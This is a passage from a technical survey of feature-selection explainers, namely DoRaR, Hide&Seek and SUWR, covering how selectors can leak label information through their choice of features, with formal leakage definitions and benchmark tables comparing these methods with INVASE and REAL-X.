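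The choice of constant also mattered. In tests on S3 with constants from −10 to 9, both selection and accuracy fell sharply when the constant was outside the range from −1 to 1. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a value that no real feature takes, but a −10 among standard normal values is an unusually large input for the network. Supplying the mask as a separate input would identify the masked features without introducing extreme values.

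In a harder test, Senetaire and colleagues placed a handwritten digit next to a picture of clothing, in random order, and used the digit as the label. Any pixel selected from the clothing counts as an error. With about 10% of pixels selected, random fillings led to fewer errors than either kind of zero filling, and accuracy stayed close to the 97% of a classifier given the whole image. However, the test cannot detect a code that uses only pixels from the digit's half of the picture. On photographs of faces labeled as smiling or not, random fillings directed the selection to the mouth no better than a constant did.

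DoRaR (double-sided remove and reconstruct), which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2023, also fills in missing features before classifying the input. It reconstructs one input from the selected features and another from the unselected ones. Training favors selections for which the classifier recognizes the class in the first reconstruction but not in the second, much like complement control in text. The selector can still encode the class in its choice of features if the reconstruction network learns from those choices, since the network could draw a 7 whenever it receives the pixel that stands for 7.

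### A code that survives realistic fillings

Even with exact imputation, a selector trained jointly with the predictor can encode the label in its choice of features. Suppose the labels 0 and 1 are equally common, the selector can compute the label from x, and feature n is a fair coin flip independent of everything else. The selector keeps n when it equals the label and hides it otherwise, and imputation replaces each hidden value with a fresh coin flip. The predictor then receives a value of n that equals the label 75% of the time.

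If the selector hides all the other features and exact draws replace them, the completed inputs have the same distribution as real inputs. But n now predicts the label, and a jointly trained predictor will learn to use it.

This code is much less efficient than one that relies on visible gaps, where a single pixel can identify a digit. One noise feature raises the log-likelihood only from −0.69 to −0.56, and the selector keeps it half the time. With nine noise features, a majority vote would give the right label 95% of the time, but the selector would keep 4.5 of them on average. It could usually keep fewer features by choosing relevant ones. The code is more likely to be useful in images, where the real evidence may be spread over many pixels.

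A predictor fully trained beforehand would have learned that n is unrelated to the label, so the code would not help. LEX also allows training the predictor first, but Senetaire and colleagues trained the two networks jointly in their LEX experiments.

### Hide&Seek: blending each feature with a random draw

Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, replaces part of every feature instead of all of some features. The selector gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives the blend

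z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂

where x̂ is the same feature's value in a randomly chosen training example, with a separate draw for each feature. If a customer is 40 and the random draw is 60, the predictor receives an age of 42 at m = 0.9 and 58 at m = 0.1. Every operation has a usable slope, so ordinary backpropagation can train both networks on one loss:

E[ −log q(y | z) + (λ_t / d) · Σ m_i ]

The penalty weight rises during training according to

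λ_t = (t/T)² · λ_max

where t is the current epoch and T is the last. In the synthetic experiments, T was 500 and λ_max was 0.3. With 11 features, fully keeping one feature therefore costs 0.027 at the end of training and a quarter of that halfway through. The explanation consists of the features with m above 0.5.

The low initial penalty gives the predictor time to learn from nearly complete inputs before the selector starts to drop features. When the penalty rose linearly with t, the average true positive rate (TPR) over the six datasets was 78%, compared with 98% for the squared schedule. A fifth-power schedule raised the TPR to 99% but also raised the false discovery rate (FDR) from 2.5% to 6.7%.

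Leakage is possible even if the mask is binary and the replacement values follow their distribution given the kept features, although Ellinson and colleagues argue otherwise. The code with the coin flip meets both conditions and still leaks. They reason that the predictor's inputs would be distributed like real ones under these conditions, but their derivation treats the set of kept features as fixed, whereas the selector chooses it after reading x.

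They raise a similar objection to a variant of their own method that uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. Swapping a fixed set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but this no longer holds when the choice of set depends on the data. On Syn6, the variant's TPR was 89%, compared with 98% for ordinary Hide&Seek. On the other datasets, the two had about the same TPR.

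Hide&Seek itself meets neither condition, since its masks are continuous and its draws ignore the kept features. With a continuous mask, an unselected feature can still pass on a good deal of information. For example, a standard normal feature with m = 0.4 counts as unselected, but its blended value has a correlation of 0.55 with the original. Several such features could contribute to a prediction without appearing in the explanation.

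Independent random draws can also reveal which features were replaced. If two columns always agree, replacing one makes them disagree in some rows. Ellinson and colleagues point out that to detect this, the predictor would first have to learn how features normally vary together, which is harder than recognizing a zero. Their measurements support this, because Hide&Seek kept the control-flow feature X11 in at least 99% of examples even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. The predictor apparently made little use of the evidence that values had been replaced. At that correlation, the other ten features predict each feature with a typical error of 0.33, while a random draw differs from the prediction by more than 1 nearly half the time.

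The next table gives TPR / FDR in percent, as medians of 20 runs on the usual synthetic data.

| | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |
| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| REAL-X | 100 / 9 | 100 / 4 | 82 / 1 | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |

Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and explain 10,000 examples, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X. Some of the difference comes from network size, since Hide&Seek had about 3,000 parameters and REAL-X about 57,000.

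These datasets are a weak test for leakage. Two to five features contain all the information x has about the label, so selecting them incurs only a small penalty, and encoding the label through noise features would probably incur a larger one. Adding 89 noise features made selection harder and lowered Hide&Seek's F1 scores to 66, 77 and 70 on Syn4 to Syn6, while REAL-X scored 68 on all three and INVASE scored 53, 63 and 84. Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90% of the features, raised its scores to 73, 79 and 75.

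The highly correlated credit card data gave mixed results. The table shows F1 scores.

| | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99 | 67 | 100 | 74 | 81 | 71 |
| INVASE | 100 | 100 | 99 | 57 | 74 | 62 |
| REAL-X | 86 | 59 | 69 | 62 | 66 | 52 |

Hide&Seek leads on Syn4 to Syn6, but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected there were irrelevant. On Syn2 it found only 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them. But Hide&Seek predicted better on Syn2, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.863, so some of the features it missed may have been redundant, as with REAL-X. In predicting which customers actually defaulted, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.770 and 0.771.

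In another test, Ellinson and colleagues used Californian housing data and generated labels that depended on different features in each of three ranges of longitude. Hide&Seek had an F1 score of 88, compared with 83 for both INVASE and REAL-X.

Images are where I would expect replaced features to be easiest to spot, because independent draws for each pixel produce speckle instead of strokes.

On MNIST images of 3s and 8s, Hide&Seek and REAL-X were the only methods that consistently highlighted the left-hand arcs, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks. That comparison relied on looking at example digits, so it doesn't rule out a code.

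### SUWR: choosing from what is already visible

SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion) takes away the selector's view of the whole input. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, define two kinds of leakage that it avoids. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, S chosen)

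This is essentially the condition that Puli and colleagues use to define encoding. A selector has no feature leakage if its choice also reveals nothing more about the hidden values, written x_R:

p(x_R | x_S) = p(x_R | x_S, S chosen)

In their example of a selector with both kinds, the label is the sum of two fair coin flips.

| x1 | x2 | Shown | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
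| 1 | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

On its own, x1 = 1 leaves the label equally likely to be 1 or 2, but this selector shows x1 = 1 only when both flips are 1. Each display corresponds to a single input, so a predictor can recover both flips and the label even though the selector shows only 0.75 features on average.

By Bayes' rule, a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when its probability of choosing S depends only on the values in S:

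p(S chosen | x, y) = p(S chosen | x_S)

SUWR meets this condition by revealing features in steps:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Compute a probability of stopping from the visible values, and decide at random whether to stop.
3. If the process continues, use the visible values to choose one or more further features, and reveal them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process stops or reaches a limit of T steps.
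5. Predict the label from the visible values.

A feature stays visible once SUWR has revealed it. The first choice has the same probabilities for every input, because nothing is visible yet. Each later choice depends only on values already revealed, all of which appear in the final explanation. The probability of reaching a set S is a sum over the possible orders of revealing its features, and this sum depends only on the values of the features in S.

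This argument holds however the networks were trained, so the predictor can train jointly with the selector, on the feature sets it will actually receive, without letting the selection act as a code. Oosterhuis and colleagues trained the selector with REINFORCE.

In the three-bit example, where c decides whether the label follows a or b, SUWR can reveal c first and then the bit that the label follows, but c must then stay in the explanation.

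### What the guarantee costs

SUWR chooses its first feature before seeing any of the input, so with a limit of one feature it cannot match its choice to the input. In the three-bit example, the best it can do is always reveal a or always reveal b, which gives a log-likelihood of −0.611. With one feature, REAL-X can reach −0.441 by revealing the bit in use, and a joint predictor can reach −0.325, but both of those selections encode.

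Oosterhuis and colleagues show that any leak-free selector limited to one feature faces the same restriction if every combination of feature values can occur. They also conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector on such data. It cannot do so on some other data. For example, if exactly one of three features equals 1, a selector can always show that feature without leaking, because its value already implies that the other two are 0, but SUWR would have to unmask features until it found the 1.

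The SUWR paper tests these methods on a problem with ten fair coin flips arranged in five pairs. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both flips are 1. The paper uses all 1,024 possible inputs for both training and testing, and computes the lowest error possible without leakage for each average number of selected features. SUWR came close to this limit. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network that selects features in several stages, all had errors below it. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features.

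Perfect prediction without leakage takes 7.5 features on average. For each pair, a selector reveals one flip and needs the second only if the first is 1, an average of 1.5 features per pair. SUWR's apparent accuracy is therefore much lower when few features are selected, but the shown values alone could not have supported the higher accuracy.

The ban on feature leakage accounts for some of the extra features shown. Suppose a selector reads all ten flips, shows a single 0 from each pair that contains one, and shows both flips from the other pairs. It shows only 6.25 features on average, and the displayed values determine the label, so it has no label leakage. It does have feature leakage, because showing only the second flip makes it more likely that the first was 1. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated, but this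 selector is an exception, so someone who cares only about the label could allow its feature leakage without losing anything.

REAL-X's result on this problem is possible because the selector has access to the label and can pick values that happen to suggest it. This can happen even though the predictor never learns which values the selector tends to pick. Given a 0 in each of two pairs, the average label is 1.125. A selector that shows two such zeros whenever the label is 1 has a squared error of only 0.016 on those inputs, compared with an average of about 2.7 over all inputs with the same two zeros. This is the prediction-based encoding that Puli and colleagues describe, and a random-mask predictor does not remove the incentive for it.

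### SUWR on held-out data

SUWR was no less accurate than the competing methods on Syn1 to Syn6, with separate training and test data. The table shows the AUROC figures from *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation by one of SUWR's designers.

| | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.578 | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
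| INVASE | 0.692 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.877 |
| REAL-X | 0.661 | 0.794 | 0.873 | 0.748 | 0.774 | 0.842 |
| SUWR | 0.700 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.896 |
| Relevant features only | 0.700 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.902 |

SUWR found at least 97% of the relevant features on every dataset and always selected X11 on Syn4 to Syn6. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives other methods more ways to overfit, which would explain why those methods lose their advantage on new data.

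The settings also helped SUWR. Its limit T was 4 or 5, which equals the largest number of relevant features on every dataset except Syn1. Its FDR was 20% on both Syn4 and Syn5, the rate a selector would get if it always revealed five features and half the examples needed only three. The stopping rule therefore seems to have had little effect on those datasets, although on Syn1 it usually stopped after the two relevant features. REAL-X did unusually badly. Lyu reports FDRs of 42% on Syn4 and 52% on Syn5, compared with 6% to 15% in the runs by Jethani and colleagues and by Ellinson and colleagues.

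On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, SUWR revealed patches of 3 by 3 pixels. With six patches, it was more accurate than a method that chose the same ten patches for every picture. It recognized one pair of trousers from two patches and a bag from four, one of them blank. On handwritten digits, it was barely more accurate than the fixed selection beyond thirty pixels. REAL-X was less accurate than either method on both datasets, possibly because its predictor had trained with about half of each image visible.

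SUWR also loses some of the speed of an amortized explainer, because each step requires another pass through the selector. The image experiments used at most 50 steps. Revealing several features at once reduces the number of passes, but the selector then has less information for each choice.

SUWR is particularly poorly suited to text. Its selector starts without seeing any words, so it has to choose a position to reveal without knowing what is there, and the word that determines a review's label could be anywhere. Lyu adds that SUWR assumes each feature is represented independently. Modern language models compute a word's representation from its context, so revealing one word's vector could also reveal something about the hidden words around it. Lyu suggests relaxing the no-leakage guarantee for language data.
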